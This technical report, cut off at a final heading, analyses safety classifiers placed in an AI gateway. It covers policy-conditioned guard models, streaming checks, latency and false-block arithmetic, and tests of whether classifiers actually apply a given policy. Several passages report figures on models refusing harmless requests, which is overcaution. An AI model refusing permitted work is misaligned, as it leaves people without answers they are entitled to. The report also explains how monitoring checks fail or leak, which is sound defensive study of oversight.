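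An ordinary guard model won't follow a policy just because someone puts it in the prompt. It has learned to label certain texts unsafe, and it can score well in training without using the policy. Developers of policy-conditioned classifiers therefore build training examples that a model can classify correctly only by using the policy.

*Shieldstral* pairs the same training text with different questions. One text praises a plan to set a building on fire while the people inside sleep. The correct answer is "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about a neighbouring category. A model that responds only to how alarming the text is will give the same answer to both questions and get one wrong. To make such pairs, a language model rewrites a harmless text to fit one category but not a similar one, and writes a question for each. This produced about 4.4 million of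 the 54.1 million training examples.

*AdaGuard* (2026) describes a classifier for records of what an agent did, and its training is closer to the agency's problem. The researchers keep the record fixed and change the permissions, conditions, thresholds or exceptions in the policy, so a single clause can reverse the correct verdict. They also keep the policy fixed and change a fact in the record, such as whether the user had authorisation. Finally, they shuffle the rules and add relevant ones that nobody broke, so that the model can't rely on a rule's position in the list.

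For Shieldstral, the agency could phrase its rule as a question: "Does this response give medical advice, other than stating which vaccinations a country requires?" Shieldstral's training questions tend to be simpler, such as "Does this content promote violence?" Mistral's reported F1 of 91.3% on unfamiliar categories is therefore weak evidence of how well the model handles exceptions.

This approach arguably makes a policy easiest to move to a new classifier, because the operator owns the policy as a document and can give it to another model. The move still takes some work. If an agency with twelve rules switched from gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a whole written policy at once, to Shieldstral, it would have to split its document into twelve questions and could easily lose a definition that the rules share. Each classifier needs its own version of the policy, but that version then works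 for every provider.

The classifier also has to process the policy on every check, which costs money. If the policy is 1,500 tokens and the response is 375, the policy makes up four fifths of the input. Serving software can often reuse its processing of a repeated opening, so putting the policy before the response can reduce the cost.

### A shared list of hazards, or a shared interface

The last approach is for classifiers to use a shared list of hazard categories. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, publishes such a list, and according to Mozilla.ai's page on Llama Guard, that classifier judges texts against fourteen of its categories. If two classifiers use the same list, the agency can swap one for the other without rewriting its settings ("block Violent Crimes, flag Self-Harm"), and its logs from before and after remain roughly comparable. However, a shared list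 can't express the vaccination exception or guarantee that two companies trained their classifiers to draw the same boundaries for each category.

Mozilla.ai, a company owned by the Mozilla Foundation, standardises the software instead. Guard models differ in the prompt format they need and the kind of answer they return, so a developer who wants to compare several has to write separate code for each. *Introducing any-guardrail* presents a library that hides these differences. The developer names a guardrail, passes it a text and gets back an object with a field called `valid`. To try another guardrail, the developer changes the name and supplies any settings the new one needs. This saves work for an operator choosing a classifier, and the post describes the library as a tool for experiments.

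The library doesn't carry the policy from one classifier to another. Mozilla.ai's page *Bedrock Guardrails* states that the policy "lives in AWS" and that the developer passes only its identifier and version. An agency that switches from Llama Guard to Bedrock keeps its program but has to rewrite its rules in Amazon's console.

The meaning of the answer can change as well, even though its form stays the same:

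- For Llama Guard, the library returns the categories that the text violated. For Bedrock it leaves that field empty and puts the details elsewhere. A program that blocks only when the list contains Specialized Advice would never block again after the switch, and it would raise no error.
- For Bedrock, `valid` is false after a mask as well as after a block, so the library passes on Bedrock's own ambiguity between the two.
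- Bedrock's score is 1 if the guardrail intervened and 0 if it didn't, so a carefully chosen threshold of 0.3 no longer has any effect.
- The library treats a text as a user's prompt unless the developer sets it to treat texts as responses.

According to Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail*, one of the main complaints about guard models is that a model's taxonomy often doesn't match the setting where a company uses the model.

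The table puts the agency's rule through each approach. The outcomes follow from how each one works and are not test results.

| Approach | "Ghana requires a yellow fever certificate" (allowed) | "You're pregnant, so you can skip the vaccine" (forbidden) |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier with fixed categories, Specialized Advice set to block | Probably blocked | Blocked |
| The same classifier, category set to ignore | Passes | Passes |
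| Each provider's own filters | Passes | Passes, unless the model declines by itself |
| Written policy with the exception | Passes, if the classifier applies the exception | Blocked |
| Shared hazard list | As with fixed categories, under the same label everywhere | As with fixed categories |
| Shared interface | Depends on the classifier behind it | Depends on the classifier behind it |

An operator can combine these approaches. For the agency, the sensible combination is a policy-conditioned classifier in front of every provider. It could call the classifier through a shared interface while it is still choosing a classifier.

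### What a gateway cannot add

A gateway can't remove a model's own refusals, so even a perfect classifier there would leave customers with different experiences on different providers. In AWS's second example, a user gives a name, a social security number and an email address and asks, "Can you help me with my account?" The guardrail masks the personal data and lets the question through, but Claude 3 Sonnet replies that it can't provide personal information or account details. Another model might have asked which account the user meant.

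Sets make the limit exact. Let *G* be the requests that the gateway allows and *A*ₚ the requests that provider *p* answers. A customer whose request goes to *p* gets an answer only if the request is in both:

answered = *G* ∩ *A*ₚ

The operator can take answers away from every provider by shrinking *G*, but can never add a request to *A*ₚ by enlarging it. The "consistent level of safety across all gen AI applications and models" that AWS advertises can therefore apply only to what the guardrail blocks.

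To treat customers equally, the operator has to either block whatever any of its providers would refuse or send each refused request on to another provider. Suppose provider P refuses 20 of 1,000 harmless requests and provider Q refuses 50, with 10 refused by both. The first option blocks 60 harmless requests, and the second blocks only the 10 that both providers refuse.

| What the agency does | Harmless requests answered, of 1,000 |
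|---|---|
| Sends everything to P | 980 |
| Sends everything to Q | 950 |
| Blocks whatever P or Q would refuse | 940 |
| Sends each refused request to the other provider | 990 |

Blocking whatever any provider refuses treats every customer the same, but the result is worse than using either provider alone, and it gets worse as providers are added. In the protein-design test, Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of the questions, so a laboratory that applied this rule across all 19 models would answer at most about one question in twenty.

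It is also hard to do because the gateway can't know in advance what a provider will refuse. The gateway would have to send each request to every provider or train a classifier to predict refusals, and that classifier would make mistakes.

The operator also should not simply take the strictest provider as the standard. In tests by Weidener and colleagues, Kimi refused the most because it refused nearly everything. They also subtracted each model's refusal rate on harmless proteins from its rate on the most dangerous group, so a perfect score is 1. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked only seventh for refusals overall.

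### Rerouting refused requests

Rerouting gets more harmless requests answered than the other options, which makes it tempting. The gateway has to recognise a refusal before it can reroute the request. Some providers send a signal when a filter is triggered, but a model can also decline in ordinary prose, which the gateway needs a classifier to detect. *WildGuard*, another page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes one that reports in a single pass whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful.

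Refusal detection at the gateway misses some of the differences between providers. In the protein-design test, nearly 16% of all responses helped with the task but left out substantial parts and added warnings. The gateway would deliver these as normal answers, and the customer would not learn that another provider's model would have given a fuller answer.

The more serious problem is that refusals are often correct. Suppose 10,000 requests pass the gateway's pre-call check, and 100 of them violate the policy. The main provider refuses 90 of those 100, and 50 harmless requests by mistake. The gateway sends all 140 to a more permissive backup, which answers the 50 harmless requests and 45 of the forbidden ones. A post-call check with 85% recall screens every answer.

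| | Without rerouting | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests left unanswered | 50 | 0 |
| Forbidden answers written | 10 | 55 |
| Forbidden answers that reach customers | 1.5 | 8.3 |

Rerouting refused requests to a backup provider helps 50 customers but multiplies leaks by 5.5. Nearly half of the backup's answers break the policy because the requests it receives are the ones the main provider refused, which are more likely to be harmful. In effect, the most permissive provider on the list sets the policy for every request the others refuse.

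The agency could therefore reroute only refusals on subjects where it knows its main provider is overcautious, such as vaccinations, and apply a lower threshold to the backup's answers. Even then, the customer waits for two models, and a second company receives the text. If the backup is down, she still gets the refusal, so whether she gets an answer may depend on when she asks.

### The same check leaks more behind a looser model

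Now set refusals aside and suppose that two providers answer exactly the same requests, with the same classifier checking every response. They can still expose customers to very different amounts of forbidden text. Let *v* be the share of a model's responses that break the policy, and *r* the classifier's recall. The share of responses that break the policy and still reach customers is

leaked violations = *v* × (1 − *r*)

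The classifier determines only *r*. For example, a classifier with a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 1% might check 100,000 responses from each of two models, one with a *v* of 0.1% and the other with a *v* of 2%.

| | Careful model (*v* = 0.1%) | Looser model (*v* = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that break the policy | 100 | 2,000 |
| Caught | 85 | 1,700 |
| Leaked | 15 (0.015%) | 300 (0.3%) |
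| Harmless responses flagged | 999 | 980 |
| Precision | 8% | 63% |

Twenty times as many violations reach customers with the looser model as with the careful one, but the classifier's flags are correct more often, 63% of the time compared with 8%. An agency that judged its gateway by the share of flags that are correct would wrongly conclude that switching to the looser model had improved the gateway's performance.

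Gaps of this size are plausible. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on harmless and toxic prompts and used other language models to judge the answers. The table shows five of these models on one of the test sets.

| Model | Toxic prompts answered harmfully | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
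| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0% | 9.5% |

These percentages aren't *v*, because most real requests aren't toxic. If one request in twenty were toxic, and the models gave no harmful answers to the rest, *v* would be about 0.015% for Llama and 1.5% for DeepSeek, a hundredfold gap. These are small models of earlier generations, and the two judges often disagreed about which answers were harmful, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The gap could be quite different for the agency's own rules, such as those on refunds.

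The two columns are almost uncorrelated across all 21 models (−0.03), so a provider that needlessly refuses more requests isn't necessarily safer. Airavata did badly on both measures.

Choosing a backup from the same family as the main model may not avoid the problem. Al Hasan and Biswas found that behaviour varied less within families than between them, but they had too few models per family for the difference to be statistically significant. The contrast between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini also shows that models in the same family can behave differently.

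The operator could also adjust the classifier for each provider. To bring the looser model's leak down to 0.015%, recall would have to rise from 85% to 99.25%, which no ordinary classifier reaches without flagging a great deal of harmless text. A smaller change, such as a threshold of 0.3 for the looser model and 0.5 for the careful one, would narrow the gap, but a response that scores 0.4 would then reach the customer only if the careful model wrote it. When its providers differ this much, the agency can't both give the same text the same verdict everywhere and expose its customers to roughly the same risk everywhere, so it ought to specify in its policy which it wants.

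## Can a response be checked before it is delivered?

The formula for leaked violations assumes that the gateway still holds a response when the classifier flags it, which may not be true with streaming. The travel agency's website shows the assistant's answer word by word. If the classifier checks the answer only once it is complete, every violation reaches the customer, whether the classifier's recall is 85% or 100%.

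People who build these systems disagree about whether a gateway can avoid this. Portkey, another gateway, checks a streamed response after sending the last piece, and the company describes the result as "informational only". Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that a classifier can check a stream sentence by sentence before the user sees it, usually adding a few hundredths of a second. Many operators never consider the question because a default setting determines what their gateway does.

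### What the defaults do

By default, LiteLLM's custom post-call checks can only record a breach in a streamed response, whereas built-in guardrails such as Bedrock's hold back the whole response until it has passed. The built-in check that uses OpenAI's moderation service also collects the full stream before blocking or releasing it, according to LiteLLM's *OpenAI Moderation*. An agency that replaced its own refund check with a Bedrock denied topic would gain the ability to block streamed responses but lose the word-by-word display, and might not expect either change.

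Operators can reverse both defaults. Two settings on a built-in guardrail (`streaming_buffer_until_moderated` and `streaming_end_of_stream_only`) make it release text immediately and only record violations. For a custom check, a programmer can write a streaming hook, which receives pieces of the response as they arrive and can change or drop them. LiteLLM's sample hook passes every piece through, so the programmer must decide how much text to collect before each check.

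When a response fails a Portkey check, the gateway can deny it, retry, or fall back to another model, but only if the response isn't streamed. For a streamed response, Portkey sends the verdict in one extra message after the stream ends, and the application has to decide whether to hide the text. Portkey doesn't send this message by default. The caller has to switch off strict compatibility with OpenAI's format to receive it.

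Two other gateways need a change of settings before they can stop a bad response. By default, Hadrian checks a stream only when it has finished, and warns that harmful content may get through in this mode. It can instead check after every set number of tokens, or check every piece. Kong's plug-in for Amazon's guardrails checks only requests by default, according to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*. Once an operator turns on response checks, the plug-in collects a chosen number of tokens, such as 50, and sends them for inspection while the model keeps writing.

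Amazon and Microsoft chose the more cautious default for the models they host. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Bedrock scans each chunk of a response before releasing it. Azure does the same. The same Bedrock guardrail can therefore release text chunk by chunk in front of a Bedrock model but hold back the whole answer in front of an OpenAI model behind LiteLLM.

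Both companies also offer an asynchronous mode, which sends text immediately and checks it in the background. Bedrock can't mask personal data in this mode because the data has already been sent. On Azure, Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation (*Content streaming*). At four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, or five seconds of text at 50 tokens a second, and many answers are shorter than that. In Microsoft's own example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the first words are sent before the filter reports protected material. Microsoft recommends the asynchronous mode for internal tools and creative writing, where the application can remove text already on the screen. It recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

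The cautious default annoys developers, though. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a developer toolkit, describes streaming from Azure as "slow and in big chunks" and passes on users' advice to switch to the asynchronous filter. A developer who switches to fix a jerky display also gives up the check before delivery. When Microsoft announced the asynchronous mode, only customers approved to modify their filters could use it. Customers with permission to change the filtering policy can now configure it themselves.

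### Withholding the last few characters

Some rules need very little delay. If the assistant must never print a card number, and the model writes the first eight digits in one piece and the last eight in the next, a sixteen-digit pattern matches neither piece.

LiteLLM has an option for this, `stream_holdback_chars`, which tells the gateway how many trailing characters to withhold. The next piece then joins the withheld text before the check runs again. If the longest possible match has *L* characters, the gateway needs to withhold *L* − 1 of them, because any match that is still incomplete must begin within that stretch. A card number with spaces has 19 characters, so 18 are enough. That is four or five tokens, or less than a tenth of a second at 50 tokens a second. (LiteLLM's documentation doesn't explain how this option fits with a custom check that runs only after delivery, so an operator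 should try it on a real stream before relying on it.)

No fixed number of characters is enough to check a response against the refund rule. "You will get your money back" might continue with "if your fare is refundable" or "whatever your fare", and only the second breaks the rule. A classifier needs at least the whole sentence to tell them apart, and sometimes the whole answer.

### How much delay each method adds

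A gateway can check a response once in full, after each sentence, or after each token. Yu and colleagues give formulas for the first two. Let *N* be the number of tokens in the response, *M* the number of chunks, *D* the time the classifier needs for one check, and *v* the model's speed in tokens per second.

With a full check, the model writes everything and the classifier then reads it once:

full = *N*/*v* + *D*

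With blocking checks, the model stops after each chunk and waits for the verdict:

blocking = *N*/*v* + *M* × *D*

With overlapped checks, the model keeps writing the next chunk while the classifier reads the text so far:

overlapped = *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1) × max(0, *D* − (*N*/*M*)/*v*) + *D*

Here (*N*/*M*)/*v* is the time the model takes to write one chunk. If the classifier takes less time than that to check a chunk, the middle term is zero and the only delay left is the check on the last chunk. If it takes longer, the user waits for the difference at every chunk.

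Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying finished responses at different speeds. The average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and their classifier took 36 milliseconds per check. The table applies the formulas to those figures, measuring time from when the model begins to write.

| Method | Total at 50 tokens/s | First text at 50 tokens/s | Total at 500 tokens/s | First text at 500 tokens/s |
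|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | 0.36 s | 0.36 s |
| Blocking checks | 3.78 s | 0.24 s | 0.90 s | 0.06 s |
| Overlapped checks | 3.24 s | 0.24 s | 0.60 s | 0.06 s |

At 50 tokens a second, the model generates a ten-token chunk in 0.2 seconds and the classifier checks it in 0.036, so each check finishes before the next chunk is ready. The customer gets her complete answer at the same time as with a full check, but she starts reading three seconds earlier. The difference grows with the length of the answer. With a full check, she would wait 16 seconds before seeing any of an 800-token answer.

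At 500 tokens a second, the model writes a chunk in 0.02 seconds, and the classifier falls another 0.016 seconds behind with each of the fifteen chunks. Checking the whole response at once then delivers the complete answer sooner, and the customer waits only 0.3 seconds longer for the first words. An operator with a very fast model and short answers may as well hold back the whole response until it has been checked, which is simpler and gives the classifier all the context.

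The blocking method matters less for a gateway than the other two, because a gateway can't normally pause another company's model. The provider's text keeps arriving while the classifier runs, so the overlapped formula is the realistic one.

### Slow and hosted classifiers

A hosted classifier adds a network round trip to *D*. If the round trip takes 100 milliseconds, *D* becomes 136 milliseconds, which is still less than the 200 milliseconds the model takes to generate a chunk at 50 tokens a second. The total rises only to 3.34 seconds.

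At Cloudflare's figure of about 500 milliseconds per Llama Guard check, a classifier checking ten-token chunks falls another 0.3 seconds behind with each chunk. The full answer takes 8.2 seconds, compared with 3.7 seconds if it is checked once at the end. The customer sees the first words after 0.7 seconds and then gets ten tokens every half second.

The simplest remedy is longer chunks. The classifier keeps up as long as each chunk has at least *v* × *D* tokens, which is 25 tokens here. The first text then appears after one second, with half a second to write the chunk and half a second to check it, and the total time falls back to 3.7 seconds.

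The gateway could also send each chunk for checking without waiting for the previous verdict, if the hosted service accepts several calls at once. The displayed text would then stay half a second behind the model, but the checks would cost more. A 160-token answer has about 640 characters, which AWS would bill as one text unit if the gateway checked it once. Checking the growing text sixteen times would use sixteen units, raising the cost per answer from $0.0003 to $0.0048 at August's prices for content filters and denied topics. Kong describes the same trade-off for its buffer, where a smaller size stops a bad response sooner but requires more calls.

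At each check, Yu and colleagues' classifier reads the customer's question and all of the response written so far. Sending only the newest chunk would avoid the repeated reading, but a chunk such as "whatever your fare" can't be understood without the words before it.

Classifiers that write out their reasoning work poorly with this method. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* points out that each new check needs a fresh chain of reasoning. If a classifier writes 200 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second, *D* is two seconds, the chunks need 100 tokens each, and the customer sees nothing for four seconds. The full check would take 5.2 seconds, so streaming saves little time. An agency that chose gpt-oss-safeguard because it can read a whole written policy may have to give up streaming for those answers.

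### Checking every token

Some newer classifiers keep a running internal state and update it with each new token, so they can produce a new score each time without rereading the text.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, timed several versions of one such classifier, StreamGuard, on NVIDIA H100 processors. A decision took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds depending on the size of the classifier. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters needed 9.8 milliseconds to write a token on the same kind of processor, and the version with 70 billion parameters needed 99.2 milliseconds on two. If *ρ* is the classifier's time divided by the model's time per token, the number of further tokens that reach the user after the classifier has enough text to decide is about

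extra tokens = max(0, ⌈*ρ*⌉ − 1)

where ⌈*ρ*⌉ means *ρ* rounded up. Every classifier they tested had a *ρ* below 1, so no extra tokens got out. The closest pairing, at 0.969, had almost no margin.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a slower classifier that loses little speed under heavy traffic. One step took 22.2 milliseconds for a single response and 23.7 milliseconds for 64 responses at once. At one step per token, the classifier could check 64 responses at once and keep up with a model that writes up to about 42 tokens a second. If the model wrote 50 tokens a second, the classifier would be about 0.6 seconds behind by the end of a 160-token answer.

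At these timings, the classifier can stop the next token, but earlier tokens have already been sent unless the gateway withholds them. The timings also depend on running the classifier close to the stream. An operator with its own gateway and GPU can do this, but a hosted service that accepts complete texts, such as ApplyGuardrail, would need a separate call for every token.

The operator can combine these methods. Cisco's guardrail proxy scans the text as it accumulates and inspects the whole answer again once it is complete. If a scan finds a violation, the proxy sends a block message in the provider's own format and ends the stream. When its guardrails are set to block, it also holds back streamed tool calls until it has inspected them, which makes sense because a partial tool call is unusable.

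A check of the full response can catch answers that are harmful only as a whole, such as a recipe whose first five steps are ordinary chemistry. A sentence-by-sentence check, however fast, may release those steps before the sixth makes their purpose clear, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can withdraw text once the user has it.

### What the tests found

Yu and colleagues trained their classifier, SentGuard, on partial answers as well as complete ones. They started from a four-billion-parameter language model, cut about 9,000 conversations into prefixes (the text up to a given point), and labelled a prefix unsafe only if it reached the sentence where the harm began. They compared SentGuard with other classifiers on four public test sets and one of their own, StreamSafe, with each classifier reading every answer chunk by chunk.

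The comparisons included Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen3Guard model that works token by token. The table averages the results over the test sets. "Caught early" is the share of unsafe answers flagged within the first two chunks. "False blocks" is the share of harmless answers flagged at any point.

| Classifier | Caught early, all five sets | False blocks, all five sets | Caught early, without StreamSafe | False blocks, without StreamSafe |
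|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% | 90.7% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 69.6% | 9.3% | 77.8% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.7% | 22.9% | 73.5% | 13.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 58.1% | 11.5% | 65.0% | 7.7% |

SentGuard catches violations earlier than the other classifiers, even on test sets from other sources. It also has a lower false-block rate, but mostly because of its results on StreamSafe, the SentGuard paper's own test set. Without StreamSafe, its false-block rate is about the same as Qwen3Guard-Stream's and slightly higher than Llama Guard 4's.

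The early-detection figure also needs careful reading. SentGuard's "sentences" end at commas as well as full stops, so they average about ten tokens, and two of them usually make about one ordinary sentence. The splitter makes no exception for decimals or web addresses, so it would split a fare of €1,250.00 after the 1 and again after the 250. The score also counts any flag on an unsafe answer as a success, even if the flag came before anything unsafe had appeared. A classifier that flags too readily would do well on that measure and badly on false blocks, so the two columns only make sense together.

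On complete answers SentGuard has almost no advantage. It averages an F1 of 88.7 out of 100, against 88.5 for the ordinary Qwen3Guard.

Most streaming classifiers look for the point at which text has become unsafe, but StreamGuard, by Kavumba and colleagues, estimates how harmful the rest of the response is likely to be. To train it, the researchers had four language models each write four continuations of a partial answer, scored the sixteen results with another classifier, and used the average as the training target. If four of the sixteen continuations are clearly harmful and the rest clearly harmless, the target is about 0.25. An opening such as "To build a bomb, first you must" gets a high score although it contains no instructions yet.

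On 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence, the largest StreamGuard flagged 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. The two had nearly the same rate of false blocks on harmless answers that resemble unsafe ones, at 4.5% and 4.6%. "On time" here means by the end of the unsafe sentence, so a user watching an unbuffered stream could have read the whole sentence before it was flagged. If the gateway withheld one sentence of output, an on-time flag would come before the user saw the unsafe sentence.

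Under a policy like the agency's, a classifier that forecasts the rest of a response may block "You will get your money back" because most continuations would be forbidden, even if the model was about to add "if your fare is refundable". The continuations in training also came from Llama and Qwen models, and the agency's model may well continue differently.

Training StreamGuard on the worst of the sixteen continuations instead of the average raised on-time detection to 95.1%, but it also raised false blocks from 4.5% to 6.8%.

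Both teams tested their own classifier, and both replayed finished text instead of checking answers while a model wrote them for a waiting user.

### Why repeated checks block more harmless answers

Every additional check is another chance to be wrong. Suppose a classifier flags harmless text 0.5% of the time. One check on a complete answer blocks one harmless answer in 200. With sixteen independent checks, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

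1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁶ = 7.7%

or about one harmless answer in 13. With a check at each of 160 tokens it would be 55%. To keep the total at 1% over sixteen checks, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.06% on each one.

In practice, the checks are correlated because each one rereads most of the same text. If the classifier accepts the first half of an answer, it will probably accept the first half plus one sentence. The true figure is therefore between 0.5% and 7.7%, and an operator can't calculate it from the false positive rate on complete answers.

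Partial text also makes each check harder. *FreoStream* (2026) describes how a streaming classifier can block a safe, helpful answer on a sensitive subject because it must decide before the answer is complete. For example, the agency's assistant might write "Some travellers skip the yellow fever vaccine" and continue with "and are refused entry at the airport". A classifier that reads the full answer can easily tell that it is safe.

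A simple remedy is to require two unsafe verdicts in a row, as Kavumba and colleagues do. If false unsafe verdicts were independent and occurred on 0.5% of chunks, two in a row would occur in only about 0.04% of sixteen-chunk answers. The real improvement is smaller, since a sentence that is wrongly flagged once tends to be wrongly flagged again. The gateway also has to withhold one more chunk or let it go out.

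Statisticians have a more careful method for this problem. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises a version by Sadhuka and colleagues, which adds up the evidence over the whole run of checks. After each check, the monitor compares how common the scores so far are among bad outputs with how common they are among good ones:

*R* = probability of these scores if the output is bad / probability of these scores if it is good

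It raises an alarm when *R* reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the share of good outputs on which the operator will accept a false alarm. If that share is 1%, the threshold is 100. The average value of *R* on good outputs stays at 1 however many checks there are, so Ville's inequality guarantees that *R* reaches 100 at any point on at most 1% of good outputs.

The guarantee depends on knowing the two probabilities, which the operator has to estimate from labelled examples. If the agency estimates them from last winter's chats and its summer customers ask different questions, the 1% no longer holds. The exact method is also cautious, so it may raise the alarm later than an ordinary threshold would. The researchers therefore describe a less strict threshold that detects more, but its guarantee holds for only most calibration samples.

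### A test on live traffic

None of these tests measured what happens to real customers. The closest is Anthropic's trial of its newer classifiers on live Claude traffic, which had a refusal rate of 0.05%. But those classifiers enforce rules about weapons and run inside the provider, so the rate for a gateway classifier enforcing a travel agency's policy could be far higher.

The agency could measure it by assigning each chat at random to a full check or to overlapped checks, using the same classifier and policy for both. For every piece of text, the gateway would record when it arrived from the provider, when the verdict came and when the customer received it. Three results matter:

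- the time until the first text appears, including for the slowest 5% of answers at the busiest hour
- the share of harmless answers that the gateway cuts off
- the amount of forbidden text that customers receive before a block

The rate at which a classifier wrongly blocks harmless answers is fairly easy to measure, because staff only have to read the blocked answers. If the true rate is 0.5%, 20,000 harmless answers will produce about 100 wrong blocks, which narrows the estimate to roughly 0.4–0.6%.

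Missed violations take more work to measure. If one answer in 1,000 breaks the policy, those 20,000 answers contain about 20 violations, too few to compare the two methods. The agency would need ten times as many answers. Staff couldn't read all 200,000, so they would have to read everything that a second classifier flags at a low threshold. They would still miss the violations that both classifiers overlook.

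If overlapped checks cut off about as many harmless answers as the full check and let through about as little forbidden text, the agency can keep its streaming display and still block violations. If they cut off several per cent more harmless answers, the agency would do better to hold back the whole of each short answer and accept the three-second wait.

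## Do classifiers apply the policy they are given?

A written policy carries over to a new provider or classifier only if the verdicts depend on the policy's text. If a classifier flags "You're pregnant, so you can skip the vaccine" because of what it learned in training rather than the policy, the travel agency still sees a correct block and concludes that its rule works.

An ordinary accuracy score can't show whether a classifier applied the policy it was given, because a classifier that ignores the policy can still give the right answer. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a policy-conditioned guard, calls this problem a shortcut between surface patterns in the content and fixed safety labels. Researchers detect it by keeping the content the same and changing the policy.

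### Deleting the rule that was broken

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran the simplest version of this test. They took texts that break one rule on a list and deleted only that rule, so the right answer changed from "unsafe" to "safe". They tested Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. They also tested DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to read users' own policies.

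| Model | Texts judged safe once the broken rule was gone | F1 with the full policy | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 26.9 | 0.2 s |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 82% | 55.1 | 8.4 s |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 56.6 | 1.3 s |

DynaGuard, the specialised guard, did worst. Suppose the agency opens a chat service staffed by travel doctors and deletes the ban on medical advice from that service's policy. If DynaGuard behaved as it did in this test, it would still flag nearly two thirds of the advice the agency now allows.

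Qwen3-4B's 64% probably overstates how well it follows the policy. Its F1 of 26.9 shows that it misses most violations even with the full policy, and a model that calls nearly everything safe will often be right after a rule is deleted, whether or not it applies the policy. That tendency can't explain DynaGuard's result, since DynaGuard kept flagging texts that no remaining rule forbade.

When the researchers deleted the whole policy, all three models called almost everything safe, and F1 fell below 6. DynaGuard does react to having a policy, but it seems to look for problems in general when given a list of rules, without checking closely which rule they would break.

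Li and colleagues also shuffled the rules, which shouldn't change any verdict. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% with the original order to an average of 74.2% across three orders. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy, at about 77%, but its consistency score across the orders was only 89%. GuardReasoner-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning, improved from 60.7% to 67.1%. An agency that adds a rule at the top of its policy could therefore change verdicts on texts unrelated to that rule, and it couldn't predict in which direction.

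Li and colleagues conclude that DynaGuard's training weakened an ability that the general model still has. They trained their own guard on shuffled lists of rules, with a new selection for each example, and required it to give the number of any rule it found broken. The guard reasons in ten internal steps without writing them out as words, which cuts each check to about 0.7 seconds.

They then altered DynaBench, the test set published with DynaGuard, by shuffling some policies and deleting the violated rules from others. Their guard scored 73.9% on the original and 72.2% on the altered version, while the 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. But the larger DynaGuard scored 71.8% on the altered version, less than half a point behind the new guard. The new guard's lead was much bigger on GuardSet-X, the test set from the shuffling experiment, where it scored 96.9% and the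 larger DynaGuard 81.7%. It had trained on other examples from GuardSet-X, however, which may explain part of that lead.

### One picture under several policies

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) did the same kind of test with images in *PolicyShiftGuard*. A photograph with nudity may be allowed on a medical education site but forbidden on a family service. They paired each of 265 images with seven or eight policies on average, which gave 2,000 cases. Nearly every image was allowed under some of its policies and forbidden under others.

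Three models recorded simple facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then labelled the image by applying each policy's rules to those facts. An image's label can therefore change only when the policy changes.

Their main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of cases with the same image and opposite correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both cases correctly. A model that ignores the policy gives both cases the same verdict, so it gets one wrong and scores 0. Tossing a coin for each verdict would score about 25.

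| Model | Average F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B (the researchers' own) | 76.9 | 72.1 |

All six existing guard models in the test scored between 1.6 and 10.5, well below a coin flip, because they gave an image the same verdict under almost every policy. GuardReasoner-VL and GPT-5.4 have about the same F1, so an operator who chose between them on F1 alone would not learn that one of them hardly responds to the policy.

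Song and colleagues trained their own model on pairs in which the same image appears under a policy that forbids it and a policy that permits it. They penalized the model unless its "block" score was clearly higher under the policy that forbids the image. When they removed that penalty and kept the same extra training examples, average F1 dropped from 76.9 to 59.2.

The training carries over only partly to new policies. The 7B model was right in 86.3% of cases with the kind of policy it had trained on and in 69.9% with policies held out of training. People got 88% and 90% on the same task. The test cases were images, while the gateways in earlier sections mostly check text, so the gap may well differ in size for the agency's chat.

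Reasoning first also helped Qwen3.5-35B, a model without special training, raising its Policy Shift Score from 18.6 to 29.8, but it increased the time per image from about 0.1 to 13 seconds. For the researchers' own trained model, reasoning made the results worse. An operator who wants a general model to follow a policy closely may have to accept a delay, and 8 or 13 seconds is too long for a check that a customer has to wait for.

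### Long policies with exceptions

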